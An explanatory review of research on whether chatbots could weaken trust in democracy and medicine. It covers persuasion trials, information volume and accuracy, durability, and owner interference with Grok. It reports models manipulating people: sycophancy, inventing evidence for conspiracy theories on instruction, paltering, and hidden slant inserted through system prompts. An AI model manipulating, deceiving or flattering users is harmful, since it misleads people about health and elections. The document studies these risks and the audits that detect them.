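# Can chatbots erode support for democracy and trust in science and medicine?

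## What is the worry about chatbots, democracy and science?

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are programs that converse in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on huge amounts of text to produce language. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center in February 2026 and found that about half use chatbots, and about a quarter of all adults use them every day. People most often use them to look things up or do their jobs, but some also ask for medical advice, and 13% of adults get news from them.

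Some researchers argue that many conversations with chatbots could, over time, weaken people's support for democracy and their trust in science and medicine. Others expect little effect, or expect chatbots to help by informing people and correcting false beliefs.

Suppose Ruth, whose two-month-old son is due for vaccinations, asks a chatbot why a baby needs so many injections at once. Asking a chatbot about health is not unusual. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) reports that people use chatbots to diagnose themselves and to understand lab results, and that nearly all of those who use them for health find the answers helpful. The reply Ruth gets is mostly accurate, but she sounds worried, and it gives her worry more space than the evidence warrants. A week later she asks about side effects, and after that she asks who pays the experts who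 advise the government. By autumn she thinks the health agencies are hiding things. When an election comes, it seems obvious to her that officials who would cover up vaccine injuries would also cover up a miscount. Over dinner, she tells all of this to her sister, who has never used a chatbot.

### The argument as six claims

Ruth's story runs several separate claims together:

1. Chatbots can persuade. A conversation can change what someone believes.
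2. Something pushes them in a harmful direction (in Ruth's case, against vaccines).
3. The push reaches core attitudes, such as trust in health agencies, and not only opinions on single issues.
4. Repeated exposure adds up, so that ten conversations move Ruth further than one.
5. Changed beliefs change other beliefs. Doubt about a vaccine becomes doubt about the agency that recommends it, and eventually about vote counts.
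6. Changed people change other people, including people like Ruth's sister.

The argument requires both that chatbots change people's minds and that something pushes their influence in a harmful direction. If chatbots don't change minds, Ruth's doubts didn't come from the chatbot. If they do, but nothing pushes their influence toward harm, she could just as easily have come away from the same conversation calmer and gone to the clinic on Thursday.

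The other four claims are less critical. A chatbot could damage trust in health agencies by arguing against them directly, or by raising doubt about one vaccine that then spreads to other beliefs. The general worry needs only one of these routes, though Ruth's slide from vaccines to elections does depend on one belief changing another. Whether effects add up over many conversations matters only if single conversations do little or wear off quickly, since one large, lasting shift would be enough. Spread between people determines how far the damage goes beyond users. Half of US adults already use chatbots, so the damage could be wide even if it never reaches people like Ruth's sister.

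This changes how likely the worry looks. Suppose, for illustration, that each claim has a 70% chance of being true and that the claims are independent. If all six must hold, the chance is $0.7^6$, or about 12%. If the worry needs only persuasion, a harmful push and at least one of the two routes to core attitudes, the chance is $0.7 \times 0.7 \times (1 - 0.3^2)$, or about 45%. A sceptic who refutes one claim may therefore do little to refute the worry. An experiment showing that chatbots are very persuasive also establishes only one claim, and leaves open whether there is a harmful push.

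A chatbot can influence people in harmful ways whether or not anyone intends it to. Companies shape a chatbot's behaviour partly through post-training, further training after the main training run that affects, among other things, how persuasive the model is. They also give it a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from a company or operator that users normally never see. An owner with an agenda could use either, but Ruth's chatbot might have no agenda behind it. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, a 2024 review by Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, describes sycophancy, a model's tendency to favour views that its user may share, even untrue ones. The review attributes this to the human feedback that developers use in training, which tends to reward replies that echo the views of the person giving the feedback.

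It is also unclear whether Ruth was manipulated. Persuasion, in the broad sense, means changing someone's belief, attitude or action through communication, and manipulation is the kind that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, uses "persuasion" more narrowly, only for giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject. Ruth could inspect every reason she got, but even if each was true, the selection as a whole might have misled her.

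### Opinions on issues and core attitudes

Most experiments in this field measure something narrower than support for democracy or trust in science and medicine. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, for instance, describes a study that tracked how far likely Trump voters moved toward Kamala Harris on a 100-point preference scale. This scale measures support for a candidate. Election campaigns are meant to change voters' minds about candidates, so a voter can move a long way along the scale and remain just as committed to democracy.

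Support for democracy is commitment to democratic rule and its norms, such as losers accepting election results. A survey might measure it by asking people to rate, from one to ten, how important it is to them to live in a democracy. Trust in elections is related but different. Ruth may suspect the vote count because she wants votes to matter. Her suspicion becomes a loss of support for democracy if she concludes that her side is entitled to ignore the result, or that elections aren't worth holding.

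Belief in a scientific claim likewise differs from trust in science and medicine. Researchers might measure belief by asking people how likely it is that childhood vaccines cause autism. Trust is the willingness to rely on scientists, doctors and health agencies, and researchers might measure it by asking how much confidence people have in medical scientists to act in the public's interest. People can have one without the other. For example, a parent may accept that the measles vaccine is safe because her own doctor told her so, and still think the national health agency is corrupt.

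The difference matters because trust also affects how Ruth responds to claims she hasn't heard yet. If she wrongly believes that one vaccine is dangerous, her son misses that vaccine, but if she stops relying on health agencies altogether, she will also ignore their advice about the next outbreak. Correcting her about the original vaccine may not restore her trust.

### How researchers measure a change of mind

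Even if Ruth were real, her case couldn't show that the chatbot changed her. Perhaps wary parents ask more questions and would have become just as distrustful without the chatbot. A randomised trial avoids this problem by choosing at random who has the persuasive conversation.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, ran a trial of this kind with 5,198 people. Some watched a video unrelated to immigration (the placebo), some watched a teacher argue for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower in-state rate at state colleges, and others discussed the same policy with a chatbot that argued for it. Everyone then rated three policy statements on five-point scales, and 3,412 of them did so again five weeks later. Because people were assigned to the groups at random, a difference in average answers that is too large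 to be chance must come from what they watched or discussed.

The team also preregistered the trial, putting their plan on record in advance, which makes it harder to try several analyses and report the most striking one. A cheaper method is to ask people how persuasive they find a message, but Chen and colleagues warn that such ratings are rarely a good guide to how much the message changes people's views.

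Trials use different scales, so researchers often report effects in standard deviations (SDs), which is the shift divided by the normal spread of answers. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) report the same result in three forms. One conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against people's views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, moved those views by 0.36 SD. That was 0.49 points on the five-point scale, so one SD was roughly 1.4 points. When the team recast one question as a yes-or-no vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the conversation shifted the vote by 21 percentage points. A shift in votes depends heavily on where the line between yes and no falls and how many people's answers are close to it, which is one reason to prefer SDs for comparing studies.

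If answers follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.36 SD moves a person from the middle of the population to about the 64th percentile. A shift of 0.1 SD moves them to about the 54th, a change other people probably wouldn't notice.

These are averages, which can hide people like Ruth. An effect of 0.1 SD could mean that everyone moved very slightly, or that one person in ten moved by a full SD while the other nine didn't move. The second case would be much more troubling.

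### Who makes the argument and who doubts it

The argument draws on several writers. Summerfield and colleagues argue that because so many people ask the same few systems about current affairs, even weak biases in the answers could shift the distribution of political beliefs in a population. They also warn that democracies can "backslide" toward authoritarianism when their shared norms erode. But their passage on the public losing its grasp of scientific facts is about large amounts of fake video and other misleading content, not private conversations like Ruth's. They also describe opportunities, such as balanced information for voters and faster fact-checking.

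In *LLMs, Truth, and Democracy* (2025), the philosopher Coeckelbergh argues that LLMs could harm democracy by weakening epistemic agency, the control people have over forming and revising their own beliefs. LLMs produce text that sounds convincing whether or not it is true, and Coeckelbergh thinks this encourages users to accept it without checking. Citizens may then vote on false beliefs, lose track of the difference between true and false, or stop caring about it. How bad that is depends on what one thinks citizens must do in a democracy. On the minimal view associated with the economist Joseph Schumpeter, they only choose between competing elites, so considerable ignorance is tolerable. On theories in which citizens must deliberate together, they need some shared facts. The paper is a philosophical argument about what would follow if LLMs had these effects, and it doesn't measure whether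 they do.

On the science side, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, worry about "careless speech", meaning plausible, confident answers that contain small errors. They expect these errors to accumulate and degrade a society's shared knowledge. Ruth's story also involves a gradual buildup, but of doubt in one person.

Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026) come closest to describing the later steps of Ruth's story in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, which is about people who let an AI system form or maintain their beliefs for them. They argue that a change in a central belief, one with many or strong ties to other beliefs, can lead to changes in the beliefs connected to it, and then in others. They add that a minority of such users could influence people around them who don't use AI this way. They leave the size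 and direction of these effects as open empirical questions.

The doubters mostly accept that chatbots can persuade people. Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, thinks getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them. Consistent with this, Van Green (2026) reports in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* that 8% of US adults use chatbots for election information.

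In an earlier opinion piece, *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon argues that the likelier harm comes from governments, parties and news organisations using AI carelessly. People may then lose trust in those institutions even if no chatbot has persuaded them to. This makes the worry hard to test with national polls, because a fall in trust would fit Simon's account as well as Ruth's.

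Joshua Kalla, a political scientist at Yale and a co-author of both trials described above, doubts that survey experiments carry over to ordinary life. A message has to reach people before they can accept it, and an experiment ensures that it does by paying people to sit through a persuasive conversation. In the eight-week field trial by Velez and colleagues, undisclosed arguments inserted into everyday chats moved opinion about a tenth as much as one open conversation did. The objection has more force against the election half of Ruth's story than against the vaccine half, because she asked about vaccines herself.

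## How far can one conversation with a chatbot change a mind?

Despite Kalla's objection, survey experiments are still well suited to measuring what a persuasive conversation does once it begins, and their results are mostly consistent. A chatbot instructed to persuade moves the average person by roughly ten points on a 100-point scale, more than skilled humans manage in the same chat window. On political questions, most of the shift is gone within a year.

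### Candidates, policies and human rivals

Most voters have picked a side by the time of a presidential election, so it is hard to change their minds about the candidates. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to chat with a model that advocated for one of the top two candidates in the 2024 US presidential election, the 2025 Canadian federal election or the 2025 Polish presidential election. They measured which candidate people preferred and how likely they were to vote. A further experiment dealt with a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelics. The chats lasted only three to five rounds of messages. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, they still moved people towards the candidate they liked less. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the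 AI persuasion?*, puts the effects at several times those of typical political adverts.

That comparison makes chatbots sound more persuasive than they are, because adverts have so little effect. Velez and colleagues found that eight weeks of undisclosed persuasion had an effect of 0.05 points on a five-point scale, which they describe as comparable to a campaign advert's effect on a candidate's favourability. A chatbot could have several times that effect and still leave nearly every voter on the same side.

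The participants in the election trials also knew that the model would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) points out, so it isn't clear that the same thing would happen in a real campaign. Knowing may have made them warier. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, gave some of their 3,208 participants a short warning before a chat with a model instructed to change their attitude or belief. The warning cut the shift by about 46%, which is a lot for a few sentences of text, but participants who read it still shifted about half as much as those who didn't.

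Chatbots change opinions about policies more easily than opinions about candidates, and the largest body of evidence is about policies. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model instructed to argue for a set position, and then rated the statement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but on average they stayed for seven, or about nine minutes. The average combination of model and instructions moved opinion by 9.4 points. Among people who initially disagreed, opinion moved by 15.2 points, though they also had more room to move.

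Participants found a conversation with GPT-4o 41% more persuasive than a 200-word persuasive message from the same model. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 52%.

Older evidence suggested that a person could change minds just as well as a chatbot. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies from 2023 to 2025 that compared models with humans. According to Tadepalli's summary, the two were equally persuasive on average, but results varied widely depending on the model, the topic and whether the model held a conversation or wrote a single message. It would not be very alarming if models only matched crowd workers with no particular skill.

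Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, therefore recruited stronger human opponents for the models: professional canvassers, debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition (four were world champions), and the top performers from a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The debaters voted on which policy positions everyone would argue for, so they could choose the ones they expected to win with. The best persuaders in each group competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Members of the public then chatted by text with a human or a model for a median of 14 minutes, while a control group chatted with a model about something non-political.

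| Persuader | Preparation | Shift compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | The issues a week in advance | 6.9 points |
| 87 top performers from the tournament | Three hours of live practice | 7.2 points |
| 56 elite debaters | Three weeks' notice and about eight paid hours of research | 8.3 points |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About eight more hours, with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 points |
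| AI models | A prompt to argue with information | About 13 points |

As part of their coaching, debaters could practise against the model, read its instructions, see how far each of their past conversations had moved the other person, and check what the model would have written at any point in them. The coaching improved their results by one point, which could be chance. The best human in the contest, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points. Among people who began on the other side of an issue, 48% of those who talked with a model ended up supporting its position, compared with 24–34% of those who talked with a human, depending on which group the human belonged to.

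Moving a slider costs nothing, so the team also tested whether a chat would lead people to donate real money. They hired 18 canvassers with years of experience asking for donations, from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. After a chat, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The sums were tiny. Compared with the control group, people gave about 7p more after talking with a canvasser and 21p more after talking with Claude Opus 4.6.

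The humans in these contests wrote to strangers by text, and a canvasser on a doorstep or an old friend has other ways to persuade. The people they tried to persuade had also signed up for online surveys, which may make them easier to persuade. Velez and colleagues found such a gap on universal basic income. In a separate survey experiment on Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, one conversation moved opinion by 0.56 SD with one model and 0.82 SD with another, compared with 0.36 SD among the registered voters in their field trial. The two experiments differed in more than their participants, so the gap can't be attributed to Prolific alone. But the 2025 trials also recruited there, and their figures may well be too high for the general public.

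### Persuasion by volume

The 2025 trials tested several persuasion techniques that campaigners believe in. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave the models one of eight sets of instructions. One was to use moral reframing, which means making the case in terms of the listener's own values. Another was to use deep canvassing, which means encouraging people to talk about their experiences and listening without judging. Both worked less well than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could, which moved people 8.3 points. An instruction to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.6 points.

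The team then counted the fact-checkable claims in more than 91,000 conversations. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with an increase in persuasion of about 0.3 points. Across all experimental conditions, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in how persuasive the models were.

For example, a user might type a reason for her view. In under a second the model replies with nearly 300 words about that reason, including perhaps half a dozen dates, figures and research findings. She can't check these without leaving the chat, so she has to trust them or think of a reply that doesn't depend on them. If she replies, the model sends another half a dozen. After six or seven exchanges she has read some 37 claims for one side. A human opponent, even one with good arguments, needs a minute and a half to write 54 words and can't produce nearly as many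 claims.

The models lost their advantage over human debaters when they were held to a similar volume of text, which suggests that volume was the source of the advantage. In the 2026 contest, Hackenburg and colleagues limited a version of the AI to replies of about 55 words and made it wait about 92 seconds before sending each one, to match the debaters. Its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and its effect fell by 4.2 points, which left it exactly level with the coached debaters. Its conversations lasted as many exchanges as before, so people weren't simply giving up on a slow partner.

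People's ratings afterwards also fit this explanation. They rated the slowed-down model about 12 points lower out of 100 both for the strength of its arguments and for how much it taught them. Ratings of how well they felt understood and how much they enjoyed the chat fell by about half as much. People also thought the slowed-down model seemed more human.

More claims do bring diminishing returns. In the 2026 analysis, persuasion rises with the logarithm of the number of claims, so what counts is each doubling and not each extra claim. Going from 12 claims to 37 is about 1.6 doublings:

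$$\log_2(37/12) \approx 1.6, \qquad 4.2 / 1.6 \approx 2.6 \text{ points per doubling}$$

This also helps explain why coaching helped the debaters so little. After it, they made 54% more claims per conversation, which at this rate should have gained them about 1.6 points. They gained 1.0, well within the margin of error.

Nobody has shown directly that the claims themselves persuade people, though. The researchers randomised length and speed, which changed the number of claims along with anything else that depends on having more words, although the claim count does predict persuasion better than the word count. We also don't know why claims would persuade. Each may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing, in which case the other 36 have no effect. Or people may not weigh the claims much and may take the length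 of the list as a sign that the case is strong. This would be the most worrying explanation for democracy, since it would work equally well for a bad case, and the trials can't rule it out.

Personalisation added very little to persuasion in the 2025 trials, though people had worried a great deal about models using someone's age, politics and anxieties to choose arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the participant's starting opinion and a written explanation of it, and trained others on conversations labelled with nine further facts, such as age, gender and party. On average this added 0.43 points, and no method added more than one point. A plausible reason is that a conversation is already personal. If a woman tells the model that she opposes a new tax because her mother is on a small pension, the model can answer that directly, and information about which party she votes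 for adds little. However, the trials didn't test a commercial chatbot with a year of someone's private conversations, which contain far more information than a survey collects.

The size of the model mattered more than personalisation, but not enormously. Models trained with ten times as much computing power were 1.6 points more persuasive. Post-training could make a bigger difference. Two versions of GPT-4o, released seven months apart and thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points. The team also post-trained models for persuasion. They used more than 56,000 past conversations to train a second model to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the second model chose the one with the highest predicted shift. This raised a small open model, of a kind that can run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, level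 with the older GPT-4o. A campaign or a government could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without permission from a large AI company.

### What happens to accuracy

Most of the models' claims in the 2025 trials were accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues had an AI system with web search check 466,769 claims and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims were rated more accurate than not. But changes that made the models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was instructed to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In one experiment, GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% with the same instruction. The post-training that made the newer GPT-4o 3.5 points more persuasive than the older version also lowered its share of accurate claims by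 12.5 percentage points.

The team estimated a shift of 15.9 points for the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, or 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. Under those conditions, the models made about 22 claims per conversation, of which nearly 30% were inaccurate.

The evidence suggests that a model pushed to produce more facts starts to include ones it has less basis for, but that the resulting falsehoods don't themselves make it more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became no more persuasive. Once they accounted for the total number of claims, the number of false ones made no further difference. The first test is limited, though, because the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, which might have been too small a change to have a detectable effect on people's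 opinions.

False claims may persuade people as well as true ones do, which is a problem even if they don't persuade better. In the 2026 contest, Hackenburg and colleagues asked people afterwards whether their partner had lied or made things up. Their answers had almost nothing to do with how many of the partner's claims were false (the correlation was 0.05). People were as likely to feel that they had learned a lot from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. This isn't really evidence that people are gullible, because they had only fourteen minutes with a confident partner and no time to look anything up. But it does mean the accuracy of the conversation depends on whoever built the model and wrote its instructions.

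Telling a model to be truthful doesn't fully solve this problem in politics either. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the election trials, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai note that the models spread inaccuracies unevenly even when explicitly instructed to be truthful, because what a model has learned is uneven. But the trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy isn't inevitable. In the 2025 trials, training open models to imitate past persuasive conversations made their claims about 5 percentage points more accurate and had no clear effect on how persuasive the models were. In the 2026 contest, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, while others were much less accurate.

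### Does the truth have an advantage?

If chatbots persuade by supplying evidence, they might be better at correcting false beliefs than at spreading them, because there is more good evidence for true conclusions. Widespread use of chatbots might then slowly favour the truth. But someone who is free to lie can invent exactly the evidence that the listener would find most convincing.

The early results were encouraging. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 people who believed in a conspiracy theory discuss their evidence for it with GPT-4 Turbo, and belief fell by about 20%. This surprised many psychologists, who thought that conspiracy beliefs met emotional needs and that evidence would not change them. Other trials have found the same. Velez and colleagues cite an average from the *AI Trials Observatory* (2026),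 a running review by Tappin, Hewitt and Hackenburg of randomised trials on how AI affects the accuracy of people's beliefs. Across nine trials, conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 SD. That is a larger shift than Velez and colleagues' own open conversation produced on universal basic income, even though people are supposed to be unusually stubborn about conspiracy theories.

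*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot can strengthen belief in conspiracy theories as well as weaken it. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked with a model randomly assigned to argue against it (debunking) or for it (bunking). Using people who were unsure made the comparison fair, because their belief had room to move either way. About nine in ten of the theories were false.

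In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had altered, arguing against a conspiracy theory lowered belief in it by 12.1 points out of 100, and arguing for it raised belief by 13.6. The difference in size could easily be due to chance. The second experiment used the ordinary version of GPT-4o and found similar effects, a fall of 12.9 points and a rise of 11.9. Despite its safeguards, the ordinary version tried to promote the conspiracy theory in 97% of the conversations where it was told to. One participant went from 49% to 99% sure that the government uses chemtrails to control behaviour after a conversation in which the model invented evidence.

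The shifts in points are a better guide to the size of these effects than the shifts in standard deviations (SDs), which were about 1.1 to 1.2 in the first experiment. Those figures are so large partly because everyone started out unsure. Their answers were bunched together, with an SD of only about 11 points, and dividing by a small spread gives a large number.

People also liked the bunking model slightly more than the debunking one. In the first two experiments, they rated its arguments as stronger and its information as newer, and found it less adversarial. In the first experiment, their trust in AI also rose more after bunking than after debunking. Perhaps this is because they had picked a theory they found half-plausible, and the bunking model supported what they already partly believed.

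So debunking was no more persuasive than bunking on average, but it produced more large changes in belief. In the first experiment, 16% of people in the debunking group moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% in the bunking group. Bunking more often left people thinking the theory might have some truth to it, while debunking led a smaller number to give it up almost completely. This is somewhat reassuring for anyone worried about lost trust, although a small rise in suspicion across very many people could still matter.

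Correction also worked. After the bunking conversation, the researchers told participants that the model had misled them, and a second conversation went through the false claims one by one. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. The chemtrails participant's belief ended at 10%. But these conditions were close to ideal, because the correction came immediately, addressed the exact claims the person had just read, and began with an admission that the model had misled them. Someone like Ruth would not get such a correction unless she looked for it.

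The third experiment changed only the instructions, which now required the model to use accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it was on. Debunking worked about as well as before, at 11.0 points. The effect of bunking fell to 4.6 points, roughly a third of what it was in the first experiment, partly because the model didn't argue for the theory in about 15% of the bunking conversations. Often it started to lay out the facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points in those conversations. When the model did argue for the theory, it was also less convincing, with about two-thirds of the effect of the ordinary version.

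This fits somewhat poorly with the idea that chatbots persuade through the number of claims they make. The truthful version made about as many substantive claims per conversation as the others (12.0, against 12.6 and 12.9), but it persuaded fewer people of the conspiracy theories. The subject matter is a likely explanation. A truthful model can find plenty of true things to say on both sides of a tax or housing policy, but fewer that support the idea that the moon landing was faked, and those are presumably weak.

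The remaining effect is arguably the more important part for the worry about science and medicine. Costello and colleagues found that most of the claims in the bunking conversations were accurate in all three experiments, and that bunking still worked in the conversations with the most accurate claims. A model can mislead by leaving out context, or by putting two true facts side by side so that they seem to imply something false. This is called paltering, and a fact-checker checking the claims one at a time will find nothing wrong. Ruth's chatbot gave her answers like this about vaccines, mostly true but badly balanced. It had no instructions to persuade her, however, and these trials don't show how much a merely lopsided answer changes beliefs.

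A fourth experiment used newer models and told them they could invent evidence. Three of them argued for the conspiracy theory as instructed. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in it by 23 points, Grok 4 by 21 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16, and all three were also good at debunking. GPT-5.2 argued for the theory in only about a fifth of the conversations where it was instructed to, and against it in most of the others, so the people it was supposed to mislead ended up 14 points less convinced. Only 3.6% of its claims in these conversations were false, compared with 89% of Gemini 3 Pro's.

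A company can therefore build a capable model that mostly won't do this, at least when the instruction is this blatant. The truth's advantage in these experiments seems to have come from what developers or researchers built in. It would be unwise to rely on that advantage, because the companies' default safeguards differed so much and anyone can run an open model without them.

Some people were much easier to influence than others. The estimated gap between bunking and debunking was 17.5 points among the quarter of participants who were hardest to influence and 39 points among the easiest quarter. People who trusted AI more moved further in either direction, while frequent users of AI moved less. Age, religiosity and political views made no reliable difference. The effects also extended to conspiracy theories that no one had brought up. What people said they would post online changed far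 more after debunking than after bunking.

### How long the change lasts

Half an hour after a good argument most people are still partly convinced. A year later they may not remember having had it. Follow-up surveys show how much is left, although few trials have run them for long:

| Trial | Time since the conversation | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues, on social media | Three weeks | 0.10 of 0.17 SD (about 60%) |
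| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), on policies | One month | 36–42% |
| Lin and colleagues, on candidates | More than a month | About a third |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), on policies | Five to ten months | 1.9 of 12.9 points (about 14%) |

The first row comes from a side experiment in which Velez and colleagues, before their main trial, paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that either praised it or gave a balanced view. The third row comes from *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*.

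Most of the effect seems to wear off quickly, while a small part lasts for a long time. In the 2025 trials, about 60% of the shift in attitudes disappeared in the first month. If the remaining shift kept shrinking by 60% every month, only 0.01% of the original would be left after ten months, far too little for any survey to detect. But Hackenburg and colleagues did detect an effect in September 2026, when they recontacted 2,782 people from the 2026 contest, most of them about ten months after the conversation. The comparison is rough because the trials used different models and issues. The size of the lasting part is also uncertain, and could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.3 points, or 3% to 26% of the original shift.

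By then, the human persuaders' effect had shrunk to 0.4 points, indistinguishable from zero. The models still led, but only by 1.5 points. The effect on donations faded further. About four and a half months after the fundraising chats, the researchers found no sign that people who had talked with the AI were more generous than the control group.

Because some of the effect lasted, it is also less likely that people were just giving the answer they thought the researcher wanted, a common complaint about survey experiments. That might explain a shift measured minutes after a conversation, but it is unlikely to explain one that remains months later.

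Conspiracy theories may be different. Costello and colleagues followed up with the believers in their study two months later and described the reduction in belief as durable. A belief about what happened on a particular day may be easier to settle for good than an opinion about tax, which meets new arguments every week. If so, debunking could have a lasting effect, but a false belief that a chatbot had instilled might last just as long. Nobody knows whether it would, because researchers in the later experiments immediately corrected the people they had misled, as they had to.

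## What could turn a chatbot against democracy or science, and what prevents it?

In nearly all the persuasion trials, researchers told the chatbot which side to argue. In ordinary use, a slant has to come from somewhere else. The company that runs the chatbot could introduce one deliberately, a government or campaign could get its own material into the text that models learn from or look up, or training could produce one unintentionally. There is evidence of each, but most of it concerns partisan slant, and a chatbot can lean left on strikes or right on taxes without turning people against elections or doctors. The clearest push against democracy comes from state-controlled media. Most chatbots consistently support established science, but at least one yields to users who already doubt it.

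### Owners who change the instructions

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to people who had mostly asked about something else. Newsday (2025) reports that exchanges about baseball and video games turned to violence against white farmers. The computer scientist Jen Golbeck got a similar reply when she sent Grok a photo from a dog show. xAI said an employee had made an unauthorised change that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Musk had often made similar claims about South Africa. Three months earlier, the company had also blamed an employee for an instruction to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump.

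People noticed the same day because the change was clumsy. If it had affected only replies to questions about South Africa, the people asking would have seen a confident answer and had little reason to suspect anything.

xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review. One published instruction told Grok to be "extremely skeptical" and not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". For someone like Ruth, this is arguably more important than the South African episode, because it applies to every topic, including vaccines.

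Owners can shift a chatbot's political answers, but they don't fully control the direction. In July 2025, xAI instructed Grok to assume that some information from the media is biased, and users complained of a tilt to the right, Fortune (2025) reported. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes how the newspaper then tested Grok on 41 political questions under the different system prompts that xAI had used over time. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right, especially on government and the economy, and about a third to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to FlowingData (2025).

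Published prompts don't reveal everything that shapes an answer, either. AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025) reports that Grok 4 often looked up Musk's positions before replying, even when asked whether to colonise Mars.

Changes to a model's training are even harder to spot, because outsiders have no prompt to read. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) compared two releases of Grok using the same scripted conversations. In each conversation, a user revealed their views on abortion over several messages, asked whether abortion should be legal, and pressed twice for a direct answer. Another model scored the answers from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

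In February 2026, Grok 3 tended to agree with users on both sides when it took a position. Its answers averaged 9.2 for strongly liberal users and 1.9 for moderately conservative ones, where higher scores are more liberal. By July, Grok 4.3 still agreed with conservatives but no longer with strong liberals, who got answers averaging between 3.9 and 4.7. An audit that counted refusals as neutral and looked only at the overall average would have found little change, from 5.10 to 4.72. Timoneda can't tell whether xAI intended the shift. Grok 3 is no longer available, so nobody can rerun the test on it.

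Outside audits like these are the main check on owners, and some of the work can be automated. *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) tested a way to detect a hidden change without access to the model's inner workings. An auditor asks the same open questions several times before and after a suspected change, and a program turns each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The auditor measures how similar the two batches are on average, then repeatedly shuffles replies between them at random and measures again. If almost no shuffle produces batches as different as the originals, the chatbot has probably changed.

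The test detected all 37 altered Grok 4 prompts and raised no false alarms in 13 comparisons with unchanged prompts. It also detected subtler changes, in which the researchers told a model to let belief in a conspiracy theory guide its answers without mentioning it. Across three models, the test missed one of 186 such prompts and raised two false alarms in 114 comparisons with unchanged prompts.

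It can't identify what has changed, though, so someone would still have to read the answers. A company that updates its chatbot every few weeks for ordinary reasons could trigger it each time. At the 5% threshold Kröger and Barkett used, an auditor tracking 100 topics would also expect about five false alarms per round.

### How much authoritarian content chatbots produce

Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026), in *AuAu*, looked more directly for content at odds with democracy than the audits of Grok, which measured partisan slant. Their benchmark, a standard set of tests for comparing models, covers three attitudes that psychologists associate with authoritarianism: support for harming people when an authority approves, submission to authority, and strong attachment to traditional norms. They tested 17 models from the US, China, the EU and Russia in English only.

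On questionnaires designed for people, the models often agreed with authoritarian statements. When they could explain their answers in their own words, they agreed an estimated 15% to 79% of the time, with very wide margins of error. They did much better on 1,000 realistic requests about political issues, such as writing a policy statement on Saudi Arabia's politics. About 1% to 7.7% of their responses to these requests endorsed an authoritarian view without enough criticism.

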